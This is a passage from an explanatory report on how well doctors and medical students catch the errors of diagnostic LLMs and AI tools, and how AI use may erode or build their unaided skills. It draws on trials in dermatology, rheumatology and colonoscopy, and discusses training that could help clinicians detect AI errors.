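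It is much harder to explain why correct explanations barely helped. Judging by the percentages, students chose the promoted wrong answer about 64% of the time after reading a misleading explanation, but the right answer only 23% of the time after reading a correct one. If they simply trusted the AI, they should have followed both. The explanations were similar in length and format, but the misleading ones may have pointed more openly to one option. Until that is clear, the trial is weak evidence that LLMs do students more harm than good.

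The students also had very little relevant knowledge. The unaided group scored 21%, when guessing among the five options would give 20%. The students had studied enough science to recognise true premises, but probably not enough to notice that the conclusion did not follow. A little knowledge could make such an explanation more convincing, but the trial did not test this, since it did not compare the students with people who knew less or more.

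Xu and colleagues compared laypeople and physicians using medical images. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, wrong advice with an LLM's explanation reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. The university attributes the physicians' resistance to experience in practice, not just to a general medical background. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, whereas other people use the explanation to form their opinion.

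Her account fits the idea that a clinician needs an independent view to notice a conflict. But having their own diagnosis protects doctors from an LLM's error only if they also have a reason to prefer it to the LLM's. The dermatology physicians in the citation study committed to an answer before seeing the LLM's, and they still abandoned a correct one in 17 of the 48 decisions where the LLM was wrong.

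### When the LLM is better than the doctor

Oversight is harder to justify when the tool outperforms the person checking it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported an early sign of this. In a trial at the end of 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six vignettes. They were randomly assigned to use either conventional resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading LLM.

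Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference as −4 to 8 points, so GPT-4 might have raised scores somewhat or lowered them slightly. But Sánchez reports that GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers used it alone. The physicians gained almost nothing from access to answers much better than their own.

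The physicians may have ignored good advice from the LLM or failed to obtain it. Barone and colleagues describe a later analysis of physicians' chats with an LLM. Some physicians entered the whole case, while others copied parts of it, wrote a summary or typed short searches. No approach was associated with higher scores. The scoring may also have favoured the LLM, because it rewarded evidence for and against each diagnosis, which an LLM can list more fully than a doctor with limited time.

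The unaided physicians scored 74%, close to the 73.3% that the Pakistani physicians scored when half of ChatGPT's recommendations were wrong. The two trials involved different doctors and cases, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Taken at face value, it would mean that the errors only cancelled the benefit of having an LLM.

Physicians have gained more from LLMs in some later trials. In one, described by Barone and colleagues, 92 physicians decided how to manage five patients. With GPT-4, they scored 6.5 points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case, perhaps because they were checking its answers. In another study, 20 clinicians worked through 302 difficult published cases. Their top ten diagnoses included the correct one in 51.7% of cases when they used AMIE, Google's medical LLM, and in 44.4% when they used ordinary search tools.

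By 2026, researchers were reporting that LLMs could outperform experts. In a *Science* paper quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin in *How typos can change your AI medical diagnosis*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Hospital reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". They considered their most important finding to be that the LLM outperformed expert physicians on real cases.

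A doctor who is less accurate than an LLM can still catch some of its mistakes, but recent trials have not shown that the two together reliably outperform the LLM alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming an opinion. However, physicians using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

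### Students who outperformed ChatGPT

A German trial found the opposite. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose three written cases with or without ChatGPT-4o. Both groups could use books and websites. Students in the ChatGPT group first diagnosed each case on their own, then entered the full case into ChatGPT with a standard prompt and could ask follow-up questions.

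With ChatGPT, students gave the correct leading diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the control group and 71.6% for ChatGPT alone. The gap between the two groups of students probably overstates how much ChatGPT helped, because those who used it may have been stronger students. On the rheumatoid arthritis case, 73.5% of them were right before using ChatGPT, compared with 55.9% of the control group.

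The students' lead over ChatGPT came entirely from that case. The patient was a 20-year-old woman with four months of symptoms. ChatGPT was right for only 6 of the 34 students and usually proposed juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a form of arthritis that begins in childhood. Using ChatGPT reduced the number of students with the right diagnosis from 25 to 18, but they still did better than ChatGPT because many of them kept the right answer.

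On the other two cases, the published percentages imply that ChatGPT was right 67 times out of 68 and the students 61 times, so the students would have done better to accept all of ChatGPT's answers. The trial therefore shows that students can outperform an LLM overall when it repeatedly makes a mistake that many of them can recognise, but with only three cases it is not good evidence that they usually will.

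Two students caught the mistake by asking ChatGPT for the age limit of the juvenile disease. Doctors diagnose it only if the arthritis begins before the age of 16, so the diagnosis could not fit a woman whose symptoms began at about 20. The students only needed to find the patient's age suspicious and check a definition, without understanding how either disease inflames a joint. ChatGPT could help correct its own error because they asked for a specific fact instead of asking whether it was sure.

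ChatGPT also made the students' confidence less informative. Before using it, the more confident students were more often right. Afterwards, the students' average confidence rose from 5.2 to 7.0 out of 10, but the more confident students were no longer more likely to be right. A supervisor who relied on students to say when they were unsure would have had less information about which answers to check.

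The rheumatology trial and the citation study by Chanda and colleagues give enough detail to work out how well people oversaw the LLM. The table uses the catch rate (c) and wrong-override rate (f) defined earlier. The last two rows compare the ratio of those rates with the minimum needed to improve on the LLM.

| Measure | Dermatology physicians | Rheumatology students |
|---|---|---|
| LLM's accuracy alone | 87.5% | 71.6% |
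| Final accuracy with the LLM | 82.6% | 77.5% |
| Catch rate | 34% (31 of 92) | 48% (14 of 29) |
| Wrong-override rate | 10% (67 of 644) | 11% (8 of 73) |
| Actual c/f | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| c/f needed to improve on the LLM | 7.0 | 2.5 |

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the LLM, but they would have scored 87.5% by accepting all of its answers. The students did better than their LLM mainly because it was less accurate than the physicians' LLM. With the same two rates and an LLM that was right 87.5% of the time, they too would have scored below it. These were examination questions and written cases, so the rates may be quite different with real patients.

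The physicians' results also help separate lack of knowledge from undue deference. They failed to correct 61 of the LLM's 92 errors. They gave up a correct initial answer in 17 of these decisions and started with a wrong answer in the other 44. If they had kept every correct initial answer, they would still have caught only 48 of the 92 errors, or 52%. To catch the rest, they needed to know more dermatology or reason better about the question. This is some of the clearest evidence that medical knowledge limits oversight, although it does not show whether the missing knowledge concerned mechanisms, appearances or treatment guidelines.

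In the rheumatoid arthritis case, the students' errors came more from deferring to ChatGPT than from a lack of knowledge, since most knew the right diagnosis before they consulted it. More medical teaching might still have helped them by making them surer of the definition that ruled out ChatGPT's answer.

### Errors that remain for clinicians to catch

As LLMs improve, their remaining mistakes may not resemble the ones that researchers insert. An inserted error is usually a wrong diagnosis of a case that contains enough information to reach the right one. A strong LLM should make fewer such errors, and those it does make may be on cases that doctors also find difficult. Clinicians have a better chance of catching errors that an LLM makes because it lacks information they can obtain.

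In the earlier example of the man with a torn aorta, the notes given to the LLM included the blood pressure in both arms. If the nurse had measured only one arm, nobody could have inferred the difference from the notes. A doctor who knew that a tear can narrow the artery to one arm could have measured the other. Knowledge of mechanisms may therefore be most useful for deciding which missing finding to look for. Most trials cannot test this hypothesis because they give the doctor and the LLM the same complete vignette.

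Gathering information seems to be a weakness of LLMs. Gilbert + Tobin describe research by Johri, Rajpurkar and colleagues in which AI diagnosed patients less accurately when it had to interview them. In some cases, accuracy fell from 82% to 63%. Barone and colleagues cite a test of 12 LLMs that answered medical questions well but often failed to recognise when information was missing or the answer was unknown. The weakness may be shrinking. Barone and colleagues also describe a 2026 study in which specialists judged AMIE's management of patients over several simulated visits to be no worse than that of 21 primary care physicians.

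False information in a patient's record is another likely source of errors. Khaleej Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* reports that 20 LLMs tested by researchers accepted more false medical statements in realistic discharge notes than in social media conversations. If an old letter wrongly records that a patient has asthma, an LLM may attribute her breathlessness to it. A doctor may believe the letter too, but she can ask who made the diagnosis and whether the patient ever had a breathing test. Unlike an LLM working only from the record, she can also listen to the patient's chest and order the test.

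Live consultations would be a better setting than vignettes for studying these errors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to this by giving physicians an LLM's suggestions while they were still questioning a simulated patient, and it too reported signs of overreliance. Early suggestions could be especially risky if they stop a doctor from asking the question that would have exposed the error.

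The doctor can also introduce the error herself. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), researchers gave an LLM each case alone, with an expert's list of diagnoses, or with poor-quality suggestions, and measured how much of the added material it repeated. As the title indicates, the clinician's input could make the recommendations better or worse. If a doctor wrongly types "probably a heart attack" before asking for a diagnosis, the LLM may therefore repeat her mistake and add supporting reasons. Because the answer matches her own, she would see no conflict to investigate and might be less likely to check for aortic dissection by measuring the blood pressure in the other arm.

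## How AI use changes unaided skill in trainees and practising clinicians

Doctors in most of these trials used an AI for an hour or two. A hospital clinician might use one every day for years, and her ability to diagnose without it may change in that time.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

Suppose three doctors use software that reads ECGs. Anna read them unaided for 20 years before she started relying on the software, and she has lost some of her skill (deskilling). Ben has had the software since medical school and never learned to read ECGs well (never-skilling). Carla trained with a version that often mistook a harmless pattern in healthy young men for a heart attack, and now makes the same mistake herself (mis-skilling).

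| Doctor | With the software off | When the software is wrong | Comparison that would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (deskilling) | Reads ECGs worse than she used to | Misses errors she would once have caught | Her own earlier results without software |
| Ben (never-skilling) | Reads ECGs worse than colleagues who trained without software | Has little basis for questioning it | Similar doctors who trained without it |
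| Carla (mis-skilling) | Reads most ECGs well but repeats the software's typical mistake | Accepts that mistake but may catch others | Whether her mistakes resemble the software's more than other doctors' mistakes do |

Carla's problem could be the hardest to find. She reads most ECGs correctly, so she might pass an examination and still never catch the software's most common error. Anna may recover with practice, but Carla has to discover that something she believes is false.

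These problems overlap between students and senior doctors. Greengrass points out that an experienced clinician may have a weak illness script, or none, for a disease she rarely sees, so a tool could stop her from building one late in her career. He also argues that mis-skilling can happen at any stage, citing clinicians who abandon a correct diagnosis after wrong advice. That example seems too broad, because a doctor who gives way once may still diagnose the next patient correctly. She has been mis-skilled only if she later makes the same mistake without the tool.

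### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced polyp-detection software at the end of 2021. As part of a larger trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement to compare colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. It excludes each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the arrival, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the software.

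The 19 doctors had 27.6 years' experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using the software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, on days without it, they did so in 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

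The table breaks the result down by centre. The later figures for each centre follow from the totals in the paper.

| Centre | Before the software | After, with the software off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |
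| All | 28.4% (226 of 795) | 22.4% (145 of 648) | −6.0 |

Detection fell at every centre, but most of the decline came from the two that started with the highest rates. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, at about the same rate (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after), but these are uncommon enough that the study could have missed a real change.

### Other explanations for the decline

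The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the decline. More of the patients were men, who have more adenomas, which makes the decline harder to explain. But the patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, which could account for some of the decline, since doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. The researchers adjusted for age only by whether a patient was over or under 60, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

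A less obvious change in which patients were examined may matter more. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on the centres' waiting lists. If doctors had already seen the most worrying cases, the people still waiting may have had fewer adenomas, and adjusting for age and sex would not fully correct for that.

Critics have also blamed workload. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, and suggests the doctors may have been more tired or had less time. However, those figures count only diagnostic colonoscopies, and the increase came mainly from slots previously used for screening, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less. Budzyń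 and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were hurrying.

Chance probably exaggerated the decline at Centres 1 and 3, because a centre with an unusually high rate in one period tends to have a more ordinary rate in the next (regression to the mean). This helps explain why rates fell furthest at those two centres, but it does not readily explain a decline at all four unless the earlier period was unusually good overall.

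The results with the software on are the best reason for caution. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% before it was introduced. The same software had raised detection by about 20% in an earlier trial, so the rate should have been about 34% if the doctors had kept their skill and the patients had been similar. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or relying on the software may have made the doctors search less carefully even when it was on, and the software did not fully make up for this. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be due to chance.

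If AI did lower the doctors' unaided performance, randomised trials of colonoscopy software may have overstated its benefit. Doctors in a trial's unaided group may be using the software on other patients. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that these doctors' detection rate would then be lower than it was before AI, which would make the software look better by comparison.

It is also unclear whether the Polish doctors lost a skill or just stopped concentrating. Osmani doubts that a doctor with nearly three decades of experience could lose her skill in three months, and suggests a change of habit instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suppose that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when the software was on. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but a doctor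 could break a bad habit sooner than she could relearn a skill.

### Studies that did not find deskilling

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The less experienced doctors had performed 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the study.

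| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After the researchers removed it, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, so the study found no sign of deskilling or lasting improvement.

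Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been temporary. When researchers measured their unaided performance, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. That explanation is plausible, but the results may differ for other reasons. The experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian study also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which may be the ones doctors mainly miss when they search less carefully.

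The two studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI use were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). At the lower end of that range, their detection rate would have fallen from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large a decline as in Poland.

The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. The final phase also came about 17 months after the first on average, and doctors at this stage might have improved in that time with or without AI. If AI slowed their learning, gains from ordinary practice could have hidden the effect.

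Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues that has the same difficulty with time. Over three years, doctors' detection rates on colonoscopies without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who had found the most adenomas at the start improved faster, and the others showed no significant change.

One study suggests that learning colonoscopy with AI makes doctors better at finding polyps without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six doctors in Poland, three who had trained with polyp-detection software and three who had trained without it. The researchers examined each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training. The doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more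 sessile polyps, which are flat and easy to miss (12.5% compared with 7.1%).

This is the opposite of what never-skilling predicts. A reasonable explanation is that trainees learned from seeing the software mark polyps they had overlooked. They may also have learned to look more slowly because of the frequent alerts.

The study included 6,000 patients, but it compared only three doctors with three others, and the doctors were not randomly assigned to their training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' adenoma detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. Individuals vary so much that a five-point gap between two groups of three could easily have arisen whatever software they had used.

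When Sánchez searched for direct evidence of deskilling, he found only the study by Budzyń and colleagues, which he treats as an early signal. His assessment still seems about right with the Norwegian results added. All of this evidence concerns searching for polyps, which depends on attention and practice, so we can infer very little from it about whether a doctor who consults an LLM every day gradually forgets why fluid loss lowers sodium in the urine.

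### How a ready answer could interfere with learning

Trainees have more to lose from using AI than experienced doctors in one respect, because they are still building their illness scripts. Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, summarises the usual theory that people learn by paying attention, remembering and solving problems, and that they may not retain information if a machine does this work for them.

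Suppose a student sees a breathless patient. She tries to remember the causes of breathlessness and is fairly confident it is pneumonia. Her supervisor asks why there is no fever, and a scan then shows a clot in the lung. The student has had to recall what she knew and has found out that her diagnosis was wrong. The next time a breathless patient has no fever, she is more likely to think of a clot. After 20 such patients, she has a useful illness script for a lung clot and some idea of how far to trust her first impression.

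Now suppose an LLM lists "clot in the lung" before the trainee has thought about the case. She orders the right scan and the patient does well. She learns that the LLM was right, but she had no diagnosis of her own to compare with the result. She could see 20 patients this way and, though her notes would look better than before, learn much less from them.

Good AI-generated notes could hide gaps in a trainee's reasoning from supervisors. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites an account of a second-year resident whose AI-generated note was "flawless" but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. *Never-Skilling* (Oakley, 2026) similarly argues that trainees who use AI can appear competent until they have to work without it.

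AI help probably doesn't always have this effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* distinguishes offloading, where a student delegates routine work such as looking up facts, from outsourcing, where she delegates the reasoning. Offloading may help her learn by leaving more attention for the diagnosis. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, similarly contrasts an AI that supplies the diagnosis with one that asks the student questions and responds to her answers.

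How much help is too much probably depends on what the student already knows. Greengrass describes the "expertise reversal effect", in which guidance that helps a beginner becomes redundant or even disruptive once she has her own mental model of the problem. A student who knows nothing about lung clots may therefore learn more from a good explanation than from an hour of guessing. Tsim and colleagues argue that the right amount of help has to be judged task by task, rather than set by a single rule for a whole year group, because a student may be able to check an AI's answer on one problem but not on another.

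### Three processes behind never-skilling

*AI-induced never-skilling in medical education*, a 2026 Perspective in *Nature Medicine* by Ke, Liu and colleagues, brought the idea of never-skilling to prominence. According to Cottingham, they propose that it happens through three processes. Students may fail to acquire a skill because the AI supplies the answers, become poorly calibrated about when to trust an output and when to check it, or get worse at monitoring their own reasoning and recognising when they are unsure. Monnerat describes the paper as a risk model and notes that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is still lacking.

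Failed acquisition would be the easiest to test. Researchers could randomly assign students to learn with or without an AI for several months and then examine everyone without it. The colonoscopy study by Orzeszko and colleagues comes closest to this design. Its result favoured AI, but the study was not randomised and did not test diagnostic reasoning.

Two trials provide some evidence on calibration. Misleading AI explanations left students in the trial by Teng and colleagues about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and ChatGPT had a similar effect on the German rheumatology students. But both trials measured confidence while the students had the AI's answer in front of them, so they do not show that months of using AI would make a student worse at judging her own ability.

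Any such study would need a control group, because medical students were poor judges of their own ability before LLMs existed. Tsim and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Cleary and colleagues in which 157 first-year students questioned and examined virtual patients, and 95% to 98% of them overestimated how well they had done. *First-year medical students’ calibration bias and accuracy across clinical reasoning activities* cites a long line of research in which practising clinicians also judged their own performance inaccurately.

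The evidence that AI weakens self-monitoring is thinner still. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* (Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez, 2026) cites a study by Ejaz and colleagues in which people who used AI more rated their own critical thinking slightly lower. This is a correlation, and people who doubt their own thinking may be more inclined to use AI. Self-ratings are also a poor test of self-monitoring, because people who monitor themselves badly may rate themselves inaccurately.

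Research outside medicine has the same gap. *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning* reviewed studies of language learners and found only one that measured whether learners' judgements of their own performance were accurate. Nearly all the reviewed studies published since ChatGPT's release measured how learners managed their own learning, usually by asking them.

Mis-skilling is also largely untested. Students in the trial by Teng and colleagues chose the wrong answers that the AI had promoted, but the researchers did not test them again later without the AI, so the trial does not show whether they learned those errors. A student might accept a false explanation of jaundice and forget it within days.

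### How trainees use AI and what they learn

Many trainees already use AI. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 85.5% of graduate medical trainees reported using it for clinical decisions, academic writing or research, and 97.1% had received no formal teaching about it. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez describe an Austrian survey of 438 students, 80% of whom had used AI for their studies. In a Nigerian survey, 44% had used it during clinical training.

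In late 2024, Xu, Speakman and colleagues asked American medical students how they used ChatGPT (*Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT*, 2026). Of the 177 who completed the survey, 88.7% had used it. Among users, 42.7% had asked it for a list of possible diagnoses and 21.0% had used it to help write clinical notes. Nearly half said they double-checked its answers half the time or less.

Only about 2% of the students at the participating schools responded, so the survey may have attracted those most interested in ChatGPT. The figures are also two years old, and use has probably grown since. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez point out that frequent use is not evidence that students have become dependent on AI or reason less well. A student who asks ChatGPT for possible diagnoses after writing her own list may be learning a lot.

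Studies of what trainees learn from AI have had mixed results. In a favourable one that Cottingham mentions, radiology residents made fewer errors on X-rays after working with AI, but this shows learning only if the improvement lasted when the AI was off. Xin and colleagues' 12-month study of 372 senior students has a similar limitation, because the students worked under supervision and reported the outcomes themselves. Students who feel that their reasoning has improved may be right, but they may also be remembering how well they did with help.

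The results have been more encouraging when clinicians use AI to practise diagnosis instead of having it solve cases for them. In one study that Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez describe, primary care professionals practised on simulated patients with feedback from an AI, and their diagnostic performance improved by 22%. Nan Liu, who co-wrote the never-skilling paper, told Cottingham that AI can give students immediate feedback and far more cases than any single hospital could. If trainees develop illness scripts through repeated cases and correction, AI could help them do so faster.

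Reviews of AI in health education do not establish how AI use affects unaided skill. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez cite a meta-analysis by Tay and colleagues, who concluded that AI-based teaching may improve students' clinical reasoning but rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. In another review, Alhur and colleagues reported null, mixed and negative results, particularly when students used AI without structured guidance or when researchers compared it with established teaching materials. These reviews mostly concern AI as a teaching aid, so their findings may not apply to residents who use it in clinical work.

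### Whether losing a skill matters

Doctors have given up many skills without regret. They once tasted urine to diagnose diabetes, and nobody thinks patients are worse off because they stopped. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that calculators provoked similar fears of lost skills in schools in the 1960s. Those fears proved unfounded because schools preserved the core skills and put more emphasis on higher-order reasoning. The paper also reports doubts about the comparison, since AI is moving into judgement and interpretation, which calculators left to people.

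Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the Polish result may reflect a sensible change in how doctors work. Their letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, has the same title as the study it discusses. When software reliably marks polyps, they argue, a doctor can spend less effort watching for them and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is absent or misleading.

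The Polish study gives little sign that this trade-off benefits patients. Doctors detected adenomas no more often with the software on than they had before it was introduced. They failed to reach the far end of the bowel in 0.5% of patients before its introduction and 1.2% after, although there were too few cases to show a real difference. In the same set of letters, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov raise the possibility that doctors using the software look for its marks instead of for polyps. They worry that trainees will then never develop the way of searching that makes the best endoscopists good.

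Allan Tucker, another professor quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, argues that doctors' skill matters even if AI finds more cancers overall, because an AI with a systematic fault could repeat it on a massive scale if nobody supervised it effectively.

Hospitals ask doctors to check diagnostic AI, and as long as they do, doctors need the skill to check it. This is the main reason the comparison with calculators fails, since nobody asks an accountant to check a calculator's long division by hand. Someone interviewed by the AAMC predicts that the facts physicians know will matter less than their ability to challenge and override an AI's output. But physicians need medical knowledge to do that well, so the facts may matter more than this prediction implies.

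One could argue that the need for unaided skill is temporary, because doctors will find it harder to improve on AI tools as the tools become more accurate. If the tools become accurate enough, losing the skill would do patients little harm while the tools were working. But a hospital that took this view could no longer count its doctors as a safeguard. It would need another way to detect errors and a plan for when the tool was unavailable. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez note that many rural and low-income areas lack reliable internet, so a doctor who trained with constant access to AI could be poorly prepared to work there.

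Doctors need to keep only some of the skills that a tool can perform, and which ones depends on how the tool fails. Polyp-detection software sometimes misses polyps, so endoscopists need to be able to find them without it, an ability that seems to have declined in Poland. If the software's only errors were false alarms, an endoscopist who had forgotten how to search could still judge whether each marked spot was a polyp.

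## Training that could preserve error detection

Extra teaching in physiology might give doctors more of the knowledge they need to catch an AI tool's errors, and practice with a faulty tool might help them apply that knowledge. Medical schools and hospitals have begun to try both, along with several other kinds of training, but few have measured whether their trainees catch more errors.

### Teaching mechanisms alongside symptoms

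In most of the experiments described earlier, beginners diagnosed better if they learned the cause of each symptom. Medical schools can teach this way across several courses by having students draw mechanism-of-disease maps, in which arrows lead from a cause to the changes it produces in the body and then to symptoms and test results. On a map of asthma, arrows might lead from an inhaled allergen to inflamed airways, then to narrowed airways and wheezing.

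Drawing maps should help a doctor form an independent view and notice conflicts. For example, the LLM's diagnosis of SIADH did not explain why the blood pressure of the woman with low sodium fell when she stood. A map of SIADH would have no arrow leading to that finding.

Daroowalla, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Mechanism-of-Disease Mapping to Promote Integration Across Disciplines in Preclinical Medical Education*, tried this with 121 students in Florida. Teams of six mapped four lung diseases in a physiology course, added immune mechanisms in the next course and wrote illness scripts in a third. For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, 8 of 19 maps fell below expectations in the first course, and none of 20 did in the third. However, a single person graded the work. Some of the improvement may also have come from copying, because the teams saw the teachers' own maps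 at the end of each course.

The students scored 80.5% on their exams, compared with 77.3% for the previous year's class on the same questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers did not test diagnostic reasoning. Students found the maps fairly relevant but rated their satisfaction with them at only about 2.5 out of 5, and complained about the time and the software. Their dissatisfaction could make the exercise hard for a school to continue, but it doesn't show that they learned little.

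Residents could learn in shorter sessions. The Brazilian exercise on diarrhoea and jaundice took two hours and still helped a week later, although it taught distinguishing features, not necessarily mechanisms. At that rate, covering 50 groups of similar diseases would take 100 hours, so a hospital would have to choose the groups its AI tools are most likely to confuse.

### Regular practice without AI

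A hospital could also schedule sessions in which doctors diagnose without AI. This would give them practice in attending to a case, forming an independent view and reaching the right answer.

In *Why Medical Education Without Artificial Intelligence Still Matters*, a letter to a medical education journal, Verdonk (2026) proposes exercises in which trainees lose access to AI, and minimum standards for what they must be able to do without it. His model is aviation, where pilots rehearse automation failures and must keep up some unaided practice. Bainbridge (1983) made the underlying argument about automated industrial plants, that operators need more skill than average because they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong.

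The comparison with aviation is useful, but it is weakest on error detection, which matters most here. An alarm sounds when an autopilot disconnects and the pilot must take over, but a radiologist gets no warning when software misses a cancer. Reading mammograms with the software off gives her no practice in noticing its errors. Some autopilot faults are silent too, but a pilot can usually see within minutes that the aircraft is off course, while a radiologist may not learn about a missed cancer for a year. Pilots can also rehearse the most important emergencies in a simulator, whereas a doctor may need to recognise hundreds of diseases.

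In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors did nearly half of the later colonoscopies without the software, yet their unaided detection rate apparently fell. If the software caused the decline, working without it on some days was not enough to prevent the decline. Practice on stored cases with known answers might work better, because doctors would find out at once what they missed.

Training on stored cases would also spare patients from having colonoscopies on days without AI, when doctors may be less likely to find an adenoma. The extra staff time could be modest. If AI cut a clinic's screen-reading work by 44%, as in MASAI, the clinic could read one mammogram in ten as it did before AI and still save about 40% of the work.

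### Earning access to AI

Under staged access, trainees must show they can do a task unaided before they may use AI for it. This is meant to teach them to form an independent view before a tool can offer one.

Residents at Virginia Tech Carilion must write their own notes for six months and then pass a review with a faculty mentor before they may use AI scribes, which draft clinical notes. *The Real Risk* (Virginia Tech Carilion School of Medicine) describes this policy but expresses doubt that six months is enough. At the University of British Columbia, students may not use scribes independently in their first three years, and in the fourth they need explicit approval and the patient's consent. The same rules forbid students to have AI generate a differential diagnosis independently (UBC Faculty of Medicine, 2026).

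Both policies stage access to note-writing software, but neither requires trainees to show that they can diagnose before they get diagnostic help. Staged access meant to preserve error detection would need that requirement.

The evidence for delaying students' access to AI is indirect. The novices tested by Teng and colleagues were easy to mislead, but all of them knew very little, so the trial cannot show how much students should know before they get access. Delay may also be wrong for some tools, since in the small Polish comparison of newly trained endoscopists, those who had learned with polyp-detection software did better.

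Staged access takes supervisors' time, since they must assess each trainee, and it is hard to enforce. A hospital can withhold a login for its own software but can't easily stop a resident from consulting an LLM on her phone.

### Practising on deliberate errors

In seeded-error practice, a trainee works with a tool that contains deliberate mistakes and then learns which ones she missed. It is the closest of these designs to the real task, because she has to attend to the case, notice a conflict, check it and override the tool. The best evidence for it comes from engineering.

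In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey asked 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid normally raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check all of this against the system's own readings.

The students first spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day, they practised with the aid for an hour. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults during this practice, and the researchers told them afterwards which faults they had missed. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly.

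In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly, then failed to report the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Student's error | Warned only | Warned and experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |
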